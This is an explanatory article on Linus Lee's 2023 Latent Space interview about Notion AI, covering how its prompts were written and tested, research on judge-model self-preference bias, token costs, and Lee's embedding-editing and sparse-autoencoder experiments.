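# Linus Lee on the Latent Space podcast: Notion AI, embeddings and interfaces

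## The interview and how Lee came to Notion

On 1 June 2023 Latent Space, a podcast about AI for software engineers, published a seventy-minute interview with Linus Lee, then a research engineer on Notion's AI team. Notion makes a workspace application in which people and companies keep notes, documents and databases. The hosts were swyx, who writes and edits Latent Space, and Alessio Fanelli, a partner at the investment firm Decibel Partners. They recorded the interview at Notion's New York office and released it with a transcript under the title *Building the AI × UX Scenius*. "UX" is user experience, the design of what a person sees and does in a program, and "scenius" means the creativity of a whole scene rather than of one gifted person.

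The interview starts with the San Francisco meetup on AI interfaces where the three had recently connected. It then covers Lee's career, the history of buttons and the trouble with AI agents, and ends with Notion's features and how its engineers write and test prompts. Despite the podcast's name, there is very little about latent space. The word "embedding" comes up once, when Lee recommends using side projects to learn one new thing per weekend and gives an embedding API as an example. He also spends about half a minute on sliders he once built for changing a text's meaning, but doesn't explain how they worked. His technical account of embeddings is in his essays, models and talks.

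### Some vocabulary

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. People tell it what to do by giving it text called a prompt. Language models process and produce text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a piece of text or an image. Latent space, which Lee also calls "embedding space", is the space of all such lists, and each embedding is a point in it. The sentences "The meeting moved to Friday" and "They pushed our call back to the end of the week" share almost no words, but a good model places them close together because they mean nearly the same thing. If each embedding had only two numbers, the sentences might sit at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3), a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. "The soup needs salt" might sit at (0.1, 0.9), about 1.06 from the first. These figures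 are invented, and real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but distance is calculated the same way.

This picture led Lee to begin seeing any sentence he wrote as one choice among many possible ones. On Linus's stream, a running notebook of short posts, he took a sentence about generation ships, spacecraft on which generations live and die on the way to another star, and used a model to look at the sentences near it. Some were paraphrases. One was a comparison of the voyage's scale to the ocean, and another was the idea that planets are generation ships too.

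### A year on one question

Lee grew up in Indiana, studied computer science at Berkeley and worked mostly as a web engineer at very young startups. On the side he built more than a hundred projects, including a programming language and a personal search engine. He had saved enough to live on for "a year and change", and he took all of 2022 off.

He spent the year on one question, how to improve text interfaces. He told the hosts that knowledge workers spend their days reading and writing large amounts of text, and that text is everywhere but not very comfortable to use. Having one question also kept him from spending the whole year on side projects. Much of any answer turned out to depend on software that could make some sense of text, so he gradually moved into AI. He later called that period his "Linus Pivots to AI year".

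The pivot was probably less abrupt than that sounds. By the dates in *Posts*, the index of his blog, Lee had written about AI as a creative collaborator in November 2021, though his two essays on interfaces to language models came only in May 2022. In the second, *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), he complained that a prompt is a poor control because it can't be adjusted by small degrees, and getting a model to be a little more specific takes a skilled writer and some trial and error. He pointed to Gopher, a Google language model whose developers opened conversations with an 800-token prompt, much of it instructions to be truthful and respectful. If prompts are the only way to control a model, he argued, then interface design is part of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in keeping with human goals. He wanted something like a computer file for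 an idea, which a person could pick up and move and a model could also work on. He admitted that he did not know what it would look like.

### The argument about notation

This drew on an older argument of Lee's, which he summarised in the interview. Chemists, mathematicians, logicians and linguists do their hardest thinking in notations rather than plain sentences. These systems of signs, made for their subject, let them handle large concepts as single objects. Lee thinks a good part of human intelligence in technical fields comes from such notations. Ordinary text is also a notation, the most general one, and he believes its generality is why it helps so little with any particular problem.

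He had made the case at length in *Notational Intelligence*, a January 2022 essay. He argued there that a notation turns something abstract into marks that people can arrange with the same faculties they use on physical things, and that intelligence is largely the ability to find abstractions and apply them to new cases. So a notation that makes a useful abstraction easy to handle should raise a person's effective intelligence, and inventing one may take less effort than most other ways of doing that. Lee judges a notation by whether people can use it to have thoughts they could not have had before, and it need not be easy to learn. His example is siteswap, a notation for juggling throws, which led jugglers to patterns that nobody had tried.

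In *Tools for thought*, a page of his working notes, Andy Matuschak traces that phrase to "Notation as a tool of thought", a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Kenneth Iverson. Lee also asks whether people could design notations on purpose. In *Research*, his statement of aims, he calls most existing notations "folk notations" because they grew through use. When he joined Notion, he asked whether language models could help build a notation for ideas that would improve on writing the way Arabic numerals improved on Roman ones.

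That comparison is worth working through, since it carries much of the argument. ThatsMaths' *Cumbersome Calculations in Ancient Rome* (2019) sets the problem LXXXVI times XLI, or 86 times 41. First rewrite XLI as XXXXI, so that every letter simply adds. Then multiply each letter of one number by each letter of the other, using a table. Six letters by five makes thirty small products:

- Each X in the second number turns LXXXVI into DCCCLX (860), and there are four of them.
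- The final I gives LXXXVI again.
- Gathering like letters yields four Ds, twelve Cs, five Ls, seven Xs, a V and an I.
- Trading up (five Xs for an L, two Ls for a C, five Cs for a D, two Ds for an M) leaves MMMDXXVI, which is 3,526.

With Arabic numerals, the same calculation takes four single-digit products and some carrying. A digit's position determines its value, so the 4 in 41 replaces four separate Xs.

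Specialists are less sure that this favors Lee, who described multiplication before Arabic numerals as black magic for trained scholars. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (Schlimm and Neth, 2008) writes out procedures for addition and multiplication in Roman and Arabic numerals and compares the elementary steps. It concludes that the two systems are computationally similar, while noting that many people dispute this. It finds trade-offs between the way a system represents a problem and the procedure a person then follows. The Roman method above needs more products, but each is simple and the table behind them is small. *Learning and understanding numeral systems* (Lengnink and Schlimm, 2010) concludes that Roman numerals have no limitation in principle for basic arithmetic.

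The comparison also has a historical problem. Romans did their sums on an abacus, or a counting board with dried beans, rather than in writing, according to *Ancient Roman teaching methods help modern school children learn maths* (2017), a news item about a classroom event at the University of Reading. Comparing written Roman multiplication with written Arabic multiplication therefore tests the Roman system on a task for which Romans used another tool.

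The example of Arabic numerals supports a weaker claim than Lee's. They usefully let a person calculate and keep the record on one sheet of paper, without a board. But a notation can also just move the effort elsewhere, into a longer table to memorise or a separate piece of equipment, and a notation for ideas could easily do the same. Lee concedes a related point in his essay about dance, where cheap video now does much of what written choreography tried to do, with less ambiguity.

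The better numerals were also slow to catch on. ThatsMaths notes that Hindu-Arabic numerals became dominant only in the sixteenth century. Getting people to use a good idea is a separate job from having one, and by the end of 2022 Lee had become interested in getting people to use them.

### Joining the company he had attacked

Notion had meanwhile released its own AI product, a writing assistant that could draft, brainstorm, edit and summarise. hunted.space's *Notion AI (Alpha)* (2022) dates its appearance on Product Hunt, a site for showing off new products, to 16 November 2022. Ivan Zhao, Notion's co-founder and chief executive, began the announcement, *Introducing Notion AI*, with the portrait of Doug Engelbart that hangs in the company's San Francisco office. He hoped Engelbart "would be proud". Engelbart was the computing pioneer whose 1962 paper "Augmenting Human Intellect" described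 computers as machines for helping people solve problems.

Lee responded the same day on his stream. He wrote that language models produce text as a side effect of how developers train them, and that their value is in the cheap, rough reasoning underneath. Very little knowledge work, he argued, consists of taking text in and putting text out. He also called text a liability, like code, and said an organisation should own as little of it as it can get by with. Otherwise, he wrote, it ends up with a Notion workspace holding ten copies of every fact, four of which contradict each other and only two of which turn up reliably in a search. He finished by calling the product "an affront to Doug Engelbart's name" and asking whether anyone left at the company was thinking creatively about AI and knowledge work.

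Two months later he worked there. He announced the move on 17 January 2023.

Fanelli good-naturedly brought up the episode in the interview, and Lee restated his view more calmly without retracting anything. He ranked uses of a language model by their value. He put generating content lowest because it needs the least work on top of the model. He valued searching and combining what a company already knows more highly, since most knowledge work aims at understanding something or proposing an action. Next came automation, where the model takes steps or writes code. Lee had no figures for how working time divides among these uses, and swyx pointed out that a lot of Notion AI was still text generation at that point.

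Lee's friends had expected him to go to a research lab or start a company. He said he chose Notion because of the timing. In the few years after a new foundational technology appears, he said, the companies that win the market also settle its default interface. The winners in personal computing settled what a window is, how scrolling works and how people edit text, and the winners in mobile settled the home screen and the app. He thought AI had reached that stage, and that Notion was still quick enough to try odd ideas and had enough users for a good one to spread. When he joined, he also wrote that a bad idea can become the default simply because everyone adopted it when the technology changed.

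The history fits this only in part. Matuschak (2021), in *Tools for thought*, credits the graphical interface created at Xerox PARC, a research lab, with most of the basic elements that personal computers still use. Xerox did not win the personal computer market, and the companies that did mostly chose among existing ideas and spread them. That is arguably enough for Lee, who wanted to learn how to do both, but it gives less reason to think that the new ideas will come from a company like Notion.

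Lee used the history of the button to show how long a default can last. Before electricity, pressing a button pushed levers that carried the motion to where it was needed. An electric button only had to close a circuit, and a spring lifted it back up. Designers of graphical interfaces then drew pictures of electric buttons, though the pictures had no circuit to close, and people pressed them by pressing a real button on a mouse. On many trackpads, even that button is simulated. Lee called the result a cascade of "conceptual backwards compatibility".

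He didn't mind this in itself. People understand that a button means an action, and he wanted interfaces to have a simple, consistent model that users can hold in mind, which is often easiest to borrow from an object they already know. He objected to conventions that nobody has re-examined, including text. At the end of the episode he said he would be disappointed if people were still using the same writing tools in a thousand years.

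### A scene and a field

Lee did not think the people working on AI interfaces were ready to do that re-examining together. He said they had a scene but no field, a distinction he credited to Matuschak, an independent researcher who designs software for thinking and learning, though he warned that he was mangling the quotation. A field has established tools, methods and standards, and a shared set of core questions. Machine learning is a field in this sense because someone with a new problem can use gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a model, and then measure the result on a benchmark. Designers of AI interfaces had demos, meetups and a lot of enthusiasm. Lee thought they lacked a field partly because AI and human–computer interaction had competed for the same money and people for decades, with one gaining whenever the other fell out of favour.

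His remedy was to bring people together. He said that early twentieth-century physics and early personal computing each owed their main ideas to perhaps two dozen people who knew each other, and he believed that the closeness came before the ideas. He may be right, but both examples are famous successes, and such stories leave out the close circles that produced nothing.

Matuschak sets a more demanding standard in his letter *Ratcheting progress in tools for thought*, which defines a field by whether its projects build on each other, across researchers and years, through a growing body of general knowledge and methods. Getting people into a room does not guarantee that. In *Lessons from 2021*, Matuschak found that his own area had a scene "of sorts", with many cheerleaders and very few people working full-time. He also came to doubt that a scientific field was the right goal, and concluded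 that progress would look more like that of a design discipline, which accumulates patterns and principles while each project remains a one-off. If so, machine learning is a misleading model for what Lee was hoping to see, and interface designers may wait a long time for a method as general as gradient descent.

The letter also bears on Lee's choice of employer. Matuschak observes that companies improve a product for its customers but seldom touch the theory it rests on and rarely publish what they learn, while academic researchers often test their systems in artificial settings, where nobody has serious work to do. Joining Notion gave Lee users with serious work to do, but he risked neglecting the underlying theory and leaving his findings unpublished. In *Joining Thrive Capital* (2024), he wrote that August 2024 had been his last month at Notion and that he wanted much more time for research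 on interfaces and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. According to his home page, he now researches and advises on AI interpretability, interfaces and deployment at Thrive Capital, an investment firm, and in June 2026 he gave another talk titled "Notational Intelligence".

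## How Notion AI worked and was tested

Notion AI began as the writing assistant that Lee had criticized before joining the company. Zhao and his co-founder Simon Last built the first prototype during a company retreat in autumn 2022. By June 2023 the product had three parts, which differed mainly in how they fit into Notion's way of storing documents.

### Blocks and the three features

In Notion, a paragraph, a bullet point and a whole page are each a block. A database is a collection of pages, shown as rows in a table. Since these are all the same kind of thing, one can turn into another. A paragraph becomes a page when dragged into a database, and a page becomes a link when dragged out. Lee told Latent Space that this single unit, which people combine like Lego, makes Notion powerful, and that he kept wondering what the equivalent building block for AI would be. In Awkward Silences' *Designing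 Generative AI at Notion with Linus Lee*, another interview from 2023, he said he couldn't tell whether it would be an instruction, a model or something else. He hoped to find it before the product grew complicated, because a late change could mean rewriting a lot.

In the meantime Notion shipped three separate features:

| Feature | What the model receives | What starts it | Where the output goes |
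|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | The page or a selected passage, plus a request | A person asks | Onto the page, once the person accepts it |
| AI block | The rest of the page, plus a saved instruction | A person presses a button | Inside the block |
| Autofill | One database row and its page, plus the column's instruction | A change to the page | One cell of that column |

The quality of Notion AI's writing depends on the page it works from. Carol Guest, who co-hosted the Awkward Silences interview, once titled an empty page "Luke and Carol 2023", meaning to keep notes on meetings with a colleague, and asked Notion AI to fill it in. It produced something like a wedding page, with a beach proposal. Lee pointed out that the activity log doesn't record such text unless the person accepts it.

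The AI block suits recurring tasks. Lee's team put one at the top of its meeting notes, and after each meeting someone pressed its button to get a new summary and a list of who had agreed to do what.

Autofill was new that week, and Lee's example for it was a database of user interviews. Suppose a team keeps one page per interview and adds a column called "Main complaint", with the instruction to state the customer's main complaint in one sentence. In her interview, Ana says that her exported reports lose their images and that the price is a little high. The model receives her page and the instruction, and fills her cell with "Exported reports lose their images." A week later, a colleague adds a note to the page saying that the export problem is gone but Ana's finance department won't renew at the current price. The edit automatically triggers a second call to the model, which changes the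 cell to "The price is too high to renew." The other rows stay the same because their pages haven't changed.

Lee found this background work the most interesting part. He also liked that the output stays in one column, which he considered a zone of influence for the AI.

### The prompts

The same "Summarise this page" prompt has to work whether a Notion page is blank or contains a bug report, meeting notes or a full news article.

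The earliest version of Notion AI ran on instruction-following models such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which take a single stretch of text and continue it. The team then switched to chat models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which take a conversation with alternating turns. Lee said the switch made few-shot prompting (putting worked examples of the task into the prompt) a little easier. The engineers could write an invented conversation in which a user supplies several sample documents, one at a time, and the assistant replies to each with an ideal summary. They could then add the real document as the user's latest message, and the model would continue the pattern. Lee had come to rely on few-shot prompting because he found it hard to describe a task completely in words but easy to demonstrate four or five awkward cases.

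Language was one of those cases. Notion's engineers wrote their instructions in English, so the model tended to summarise even French documents in English. They could tell it to answer in the user's language, but Lee found examples much more effective: a summary of an English document, a summary of a French support ticket, and a suitable response to an empty page that should have been in Korean. These examples show the model how to match the document's language and how to handle a blank page.

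These examples made some prompts thousands of tokens long. swyx objected that this left less room for the user's document in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Lee conceded that Notion might have to cut a 5,000-token document short before translating it. He wasn't very concerned, because engineers could compress the prompts by training the model further and context windows kept growing.

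### Testing with a model as the judge

Every new example could also break a case that used to work, so the team needed tests. Lee described the setup as "basically a for loop over a list of test cases". Each case contains a document and a request. The program runs the current prompt on them, then asks a language model to check the result, for example whether it looks like a reasonable summary or is in the right language. The team wrote some cases by hand and drew others from users who had agreed to share feedback.

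swyx asked whether the same model did the writing and the judging, and whether Lee worried about models being biased towards themselves. "Oh, no, that's not a worry that we have," Lee said. He couldn't remember whether Notion used different models for the two jobs, but thought it sensible to spend more on the judge than on the writer.

Later evidence suggests that answer was too relaxed. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers. Three people also rated every answer, so the researchers could check whether a model scored its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own developer, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. The effects were small, but scores bunched near the top of the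 scale, and the bias was about as large as a 0.02 gap between two leading models. For most models the bias was weaker on summaries than on open questions, which is good news for Notion, but the summary data was older and may have been in the judges' training data.

Notion's judge gives a pass or a fail. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges of this kind for bias toward their own outputs. They used tasks that ordinary code can check, such as writing a reply without commas, and looked only at outputs that had failed. The bias score is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures would score 1.5. On instruction-following, eleven of twelve judges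 scored above 1, but only two of those results were statistically significant. On programming problems GPT-5 scored about 20, but 97% of its verdicts there were correct, so the ratio probably compares one rare kind of error with an even rarer one. A majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

A judge model may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't recognise wrong answers to problems it can't solve, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier experiments with a control for this. When the judge's own wrong answer was replaced with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the judge often still voted for it. On one set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning, but only 6.8 points of that remained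 once the researchers subtracted its votes for other models' inferior answers. Across all the experiments, about half of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant.

Using a different judge from the same developer doesn't solve the problem either. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open-weight models, never letting a judge see its own answers. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, to avoid mistaking a strong family that deserved to win for a biased one. Gemma answers, for example, received 54.3% of the available support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% on average from the other three. All four families showed this advantage, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A separate, bigger fault was that swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of comparisons.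 Notion's tests, as Lee described them, avoid this fault because they judge one output at a time.

Lee's attitude still made sense for his purpose. When an engineer edits a prompt and reruns the tests, the same models write and judge the output, so a steady bias affects the old and new results about equally and mostly cancels out. The bias matters much more when a company compares models from different developers, and Notion had just moved from one kind of model to another. Leniency can also hide failures that were there all along. An ordinary language-detection program could check something as simple as the language of a summary without this bias.

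### What a test run cost

While prototyping autofill, Lee ran it on a database of about 6,000 pages, asking only for summaries. The run used two or three million tokens in about twenty minutes and cost $5 or $6, which he compared to the price of a nice coffee.

That is about a tenth of a cent per page. Lee's figures imply a price of $1.67 to $3 per million tokens and only 330 to 500 tokens per page. He called the pages fairly long, so either his numbers were rough or the prototype cut the pages short. The prototype can't have used one of Notion's long prompts. Sending a 2,000-token prompt 6,000 times would use 12 million tokens, not counting the pages, and add $20 to $36 at those rates.

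Notion AI cost around $10 a month at the time, and swyx joked that there were ways to make Notion lose money. Autofill makes this easy, since it runs again whenever a page changes. If all 6,000 pages changed every working day, Notion's bill would be over $100 a month.

Lee expected falling prices to solve this problem. When asked what had happened faster than he expected, he named the drop in the cost per token and the growth in context windows. He had assumed that cost and context length would limit what he could design, but instead he could wait a few months for OpenAI to make a model ten times cheaper. swyx replied that people building products would use up these savings, as software tends to use up gains in hardware speed.

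swyx's prediction has held up better. In Latent Space's *Notion's Token Town*, a 2026 interview with Last and with Sarah Sachs, who runs AI engineering at Notion, Sachs complained that the leading models were becoming more capable and more expensive together. GPT-5.4, she said, cost 40% more than GPT-5.2. Cheaper open-weight models were catching up with the reasoning models of a few months earlier, so a given level of ability probably did keep getting cheaper. But Notion was now asking for far more. Sachs said that running an agent, a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, on Anthropic's expensive Opus model for every autofill cell would cost billions of dollars. Notion therefore charges for its newer agents by use, through credits.

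In their interviews, Lee and Sachs both suggested saving money by calling the model less. To find the dates in a document, for example, Lee suggested asking a model once to write a small search pattern that ordinary software can rerun for almost nothing. Sachs made the same argument in 2026 about tasks that don't need a language model each time.

Lee was right about the size of context windows. He had been impressed by Anthropic's window of 100,000 tokens, and the best models now accept millions. But in the conference talk *Context Engineering at the Frontier*, Lee (2026) calls longer windows "an expensive and incomplete workaround", because everything in the window competes for the model's limited attention.

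He also said that "in a couple of years we're going to do something better than transformers". The transformer is the neural network design behind the language models of 2023. Two years later, in mid-2025, the leading models with published designs were still transformers, although some replaced part of the design with components that need less computation. Most leading companies keep their designs secret, so it is harder to tell whether this is still true in late 2026. When Last and Sachs explained why Notion's agents finally worked, they talked about reasoning, tool use and reliability and never mentioned a new architecture, which may be a sign that nothing had replaced the transformer.

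### Documents as graphs

Fanelli asked whether Notion's AI could work across linked pages instead of one page at a time. Lee answered with an idea from his year of independent work. A code file is just text, but programmers think of it as a graph, a set of items joined by references. A function has a definition, places where other code calls it, and tests. Code editors let programmers jump between these with commands such as "go to definition".

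Lee thought that ordinary documents have a similar structure, only fuzzier. A textbook defines a new term in one place, uses it in others and may illustrate it with a figure. Other passages may disagree with an idea or cite it. He wanted an editor that let a reader, or an AI, follow all these connections. A company's Notion workspace seemed a good place to try this because its pages are already in one place and many link to each other. He had built a small version for himself, a note-taking program that highlighted keywords as he typed and showed where he had used them before.

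References between documents are harder to follow than references in code because they aren't exact. A program can find every call to a function with certainty, but it has to guess whether two pages about "the spring launch" refer to the same launch. An agent that follows every plausible connection will also collect a lot of irrelevant text.

Lee's 2026 talk centres on that second problem. It describes Puck, a general assistant at Thrive Capital that began as a chatbot with simple document retrieval. Lee now treats choosing what to put in a model's context as a search problem at every stage, from indexing documents to running the smaller agents that carry out part of a job. He treats databases, search indexes and tools as different ways to look for useful information among noise. Puck also has to combine up-to-date database records with documents that are incomplete and often contradict each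 other, much as some passages in Lee's graph do.

The two ideas are compatible, since an agent can search by following links. But the graph is meant to show readers more information, while the 2026 version is designed for a model that has to work with a limited amount. I expect the graph to help most in documents whose references are nearly as exact as code, such as contracts and technical specifications.

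Notion has had to adapt its own search in a similar way. It launched Q&A, a feature for asking questions, later in 2023, the week that Unsupervised Learning released *Notion AI Engineer Linus Lee*. Sachs said that by 2026 agents made most of the searches on the business plans that include AI. A person cares a great deal whether the right page comes first or sixth, but an agent can manage if the page is anywhere in the top hundred. Notion also no longer spends much time choosing embeddings for search, because other changes help more.

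### What Notion has rebuilt since

Last told Latent Space that Notion had built its agents four or five times. In the first attempt, in late 2022, the model wrote JavaScript to operate Notion, but models were not yet good enough at writing code. Next the engineers invented a format in XML, a markup language, that converted to blocks and back without losing anything. The format was convenient for Notion but worked badly for the models because the engineers had to explain it in the prompt. They replaced it with a version of Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text that models already handled well, and accepted that some detail would be lost. For databases, they replaced Notion's own query format with the one used by SQLite, a common database program. Last said the big improvement came in early 2025 with a new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

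Notion has mostly stopped using the worked examples that Lee relied on. Sachs said that they had all ended up in one long prompt, where examples competed with each other and their order affected the results, so only five or six people could approve changes. Notion now gives the model a description of each tool and its purpose, written by the team responsible for that feature. But with so many descriptions in the prompt, even answering "hello" took thousands of tokens. At the time of the interview, Notion was about to release a version that has more than a hundred tools but shows the model only the ones it needs.

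Notion's testing has since grown from the for loop into three sets of tests. Regression tests, like Lee's, check that old cases still work. Notion uses a second set to decide whether a feature is ready to launch, which might require passing 80% or 90% of the cases. The third set is deliberately hard, with a target pass rate of about 30%. Notion added it after models began passing nearly every test, which meant the company could tell Anthropic and OpenAI little about a new model except that it was no worse.

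Notion released its first agent to customers later in 2025. Custom Agents took until early 2026 because they work in the background and Notion wanted them to be more reliable. According to Notion's *What's New*, they start without a prompt, either on a schedule or in response to an event. In its April release notes, Notion (2026) announced a new autofill that runs these agents inside databases.

Notion seems to have managed without the new building block that Lee was looking for. To give an agent a memory, a user creates an ordinary page or database and lets the agent edit it, so there is no special memory system. One agent can pass work to another by adding a row to a database that the other monitors.

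## Changing text by editing its embedding

Fanelli remembered a writing tool from the San Francisco meetup that let people drag a tone onto a paragraph, like a brush, and had a language model rewrite the paragraph to match. Lee said he had prototyped something similar in 2022, with separate sliders for how long a text was, how philosophical it was and how positive or negative it sounded. He found the distinction between preset brushes and "continuous control" interesting.

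A brush can make a sentence gloomy, while a slider lets the user make it slightly gloomier and then undo half of that change. Lee had already complained that prompts don't allow such small adjustments. *The Hidden Life of Embeddings* (Lee, 2023), his talk at an AI engineering conference that October, compared prompting a model to steering a car from the back seat with a pool noodle. In the talk, he also showed one way to build such sliders, and he released the text models behind it at the event.

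### Encode, move, decode

Lee calls these models Contra. Each is an autoencoder, a neural network with an encoder that turns text into an embedding and a decoder that rebuilds the text from it. Most embedding models have no decoder, because search engines only compare embeddings.

Lee started from T5, a Google language model that already had both an encoder and a decoder. T5's decoder can draw on a separate list of numbers for every token of the input. Lee compressed these into a single list and gave his decoder only that. Using English Wikipedia text, he hid 30% of the tokens at random and trained the model to rebuild the whole passage. *Bottleneck T5*, Lee's page documenting the models, lists four sizes. The smallest has 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and produces embeddings of 512 numbers, and the largest has 3 billion and produces embeddings of 2,048.

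The rebuilt text is only approximately right. On that page, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" comes back intact, but "My name is Linus" comes back as "I'm named after Linus".

An edit takes three steps:

1. Encode the text as an embedding, z.
2. Move it to z + αv, where v is a direction in latent space and α is the position of the slider.
3. Decode the result.

Lee got his directions by averaging the embeddings of example texts. Suppose the embeddings of some short texts average (0.2, 0.5) and those of some long texts average (0.6, 0.3). Subtracting the long average from the short one gives (−0.4, 0.2), a direction for "shorter". With α at 1, a sentence's embedding moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.2, 1.0). Contra then rescales the embedding to length 1, about (0.20, 0.98), and decodes it.

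The rescaling limits how far a slider can usefully go. As α grows, the original sentence makes up a smaller share of the total, until the decoder receives little except the direction and produces new text instead of an edited version of the original.

### The October 2023 demonstrations

On stage, Lee worked mostly with one description of *Diaspora*, a science-fiction novel by Greg Egan. When he decoded the largest embedding, the text kept the book's title. When he decoded random points nearby, the title was wrong or missing, and Greg was replaced by a different person. Moving in the "shorter" direction shortened the description but kept its topic, and moving further shortened it again. He then copied a version he liked and made the copy more negative.

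He also used the directions to measure text. He had ChatGPT write a pessimistic version of the description, full of nihilism and futile quests, and checked how far each version lay along several directions. The pessimistic version was much further along the negative direction, though the two were about the same length.

Lee also tried a cruder operation, joining the first half of one text's embedding to the second half of another's, and got readable sentences with traits of both. His decoder could also recover the word "Diaspora" from an embedding made by OpenAI's model, with a small added layer that translated between that model's latent space and his own.

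Lee's edits to images had mixed results. Using CLIP, an OpenAI model that places pictures and captions in the same latent space, he subtracted the embedding for a smiling man from the embedding of his own photograph and added the one for a sad, crying man. The new pictures showed him looking miserable. When he tried to add a beach the same way, none appeared.

A live demo doesn't show how often edits fail, and most of the text edits started from one encyclopedic passage, the kind of text Contra handles best. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* (2025) reports running a technical paragraph through Contra, which turned "T5 Bottleneck" into "TomatoBox" and an embedding size of 1,024 into "1025 pixels". SONAR, a much more heavily trained autoencoder from Meta, returned the paragraph almost word for word. Yet when a reader tried adding and subtracting meanings in SONAR's latent space, most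 attempts failed. These trials were few and informal, but they suggest that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee good editing.

### Finding the sliders automatically

Another weakness of averaging is that someone must think of an attribute and collect examples of it before building a slider for it. Prism was Lee's attempt to find the attributes automatically. He did most of the research at Notion between December 2023 and February 2024 and published it in June 2024.

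Prism builds on interpretability research at Anthropic and elsewhere. The idea is that a model represents each attribute, or feature, as a direction in latent space, and that it can represent far more features than it has dimensions because any one sentence involves only a few of them. Cooking and computer memory can have overlapping directions, since few sentences are about both.

Lee split a public text collection into about 31 million sentences and encoded each with Contra. He then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert each embedding into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the embedding from that list. If x is the embedding, f the list of features and x̂ the rebuilt embedding, then:

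f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training sets the values in the grids W₁ and W₂ and the lists b₁ and b₂. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. For each sentence, training tries to reduce the following loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. The second adds a penalty for every feature in use, weighted by λ. If λ is zero, nothing keeps the list sparse. If it is high from the start, many features go permanently to zero, so Lee raised it gradually over the first quarter of training.

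The version he recommended finds about 8,000 features in embeddings of 1,024 numbers. He also trained networks with two, four and eight times as many features, but got no good results from them.

To name each feature, Lee showed GPT-4 up to fifty sentences in which the feature was especially strong, along with some in which it wasn't, and asked what set the first group apart. GPT-4 then estimated what share of each group fitted its label, and the difference between the two shares was the label's confidence score. If "written in French" fits 96% of the strong examples and 1% of the others, it scores 0.95. Vague labels such as "coherent, factual English sentences" fit nearly everything in both groups and score about zero, so Lee filtered them out. The remaining features included mentions of the numbers 12 or 13 and sentences beginning with "Despite".

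GPT-4 graded its own work, so these scores may be too high. Lee also acknowledged that labels based on the strongest examples can miss a second meaning that shows up only when the feature is weaker.

### Three ways to make an edit

Lee compared three editing methods on a description of his own research, which ended with the hope of helping people become "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers". He increased the strength of a feature labelled "Nautical terms and situations".

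| Method | How it changes the embedding | What the ending became |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds the feature's direction | "navigate faster and more dreamily" |
| Sparse-autoencoder intervention | Converts the embedding to features, changes one value and converts back | "more proficient and more brilliant navigators" |
| Feature gradients | Starts with addition, then adjusts the embedding in small steps to undo changes to other features | "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers" |

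Addition makes the text strongly nautical but loses much of the wording, because it also changes features that overlap with the one being edited. For example, the features "economics" and "the US government", which often occur together, might have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding twice the government direction moves the embedding by (1.2, 1.6), which raises the government feature by 2, as intended, but also raises economics by 1.2.

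A better move is (0, 2.5), which raises the government feature by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 without changing the economics feature. Feature gradients search for such a move when there are thousands of features. After the initial addition, an optimiser converts the embedding to features, measures how far they are from the desired values and adjusts the embedding to reduce the gap. It repeats this 500 times by default. The corrected move is longer than the original one (2.5 instead of 2), so a more precise edit can move the embedding further from where it started.

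The intervention method is also meant to limit the overlap by changing the value in the list of features instead of in the embedding. It adds back whatever part of the original embedding the sparse autoencoder couldn't rebuild.

After hundreds of edits, Lee had the impression that addition suited broad changes of topic or style, where related features should change together, and that feature gradients suited narrow changes, such as adding a particular word.

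Even the best nautical edit is less precise than its last few words suggest. The original read "I prototype software interfaces", but all three versions are about a woman, and the feature-gradient version has her training a crew. The mention of software is also gone. "She" also appears in an edit that had nothing to do with ships, so it probably comes from the decoder, which was trained on encyclopedia articles.

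Feature gradients also can't fix a feature that combines several attributes. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, point out that ordinary sparse autoencoders aren't guaranteed to recover separate concepts. One feature may blend several, and turning it up then changes all of them. Their alternative learns from the differences between pairs of texts. A "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three ways but share a shape and object, so there are fewer concepts to separate. They prove that this method recovers the concepts that vary if the language model represents concepts as directions and the pairs are varied enough.

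Lee had picked the Prism examples by hand and had not studied the features systematically. He said the method could not yet compete with prompting a larger model for general editing.

In his essay *Synthesizer for thought* (2024), Lee argued that a mathematical model of sound had made the synthesizer possible, and that features might make a similar tool possible for writing. He imagined a toolbar with sliders for narrative or technical content, and a library where writers could share styles as musicians share sounds. He also claimed that features combine "much more cleanly" than instructions in a prompt.

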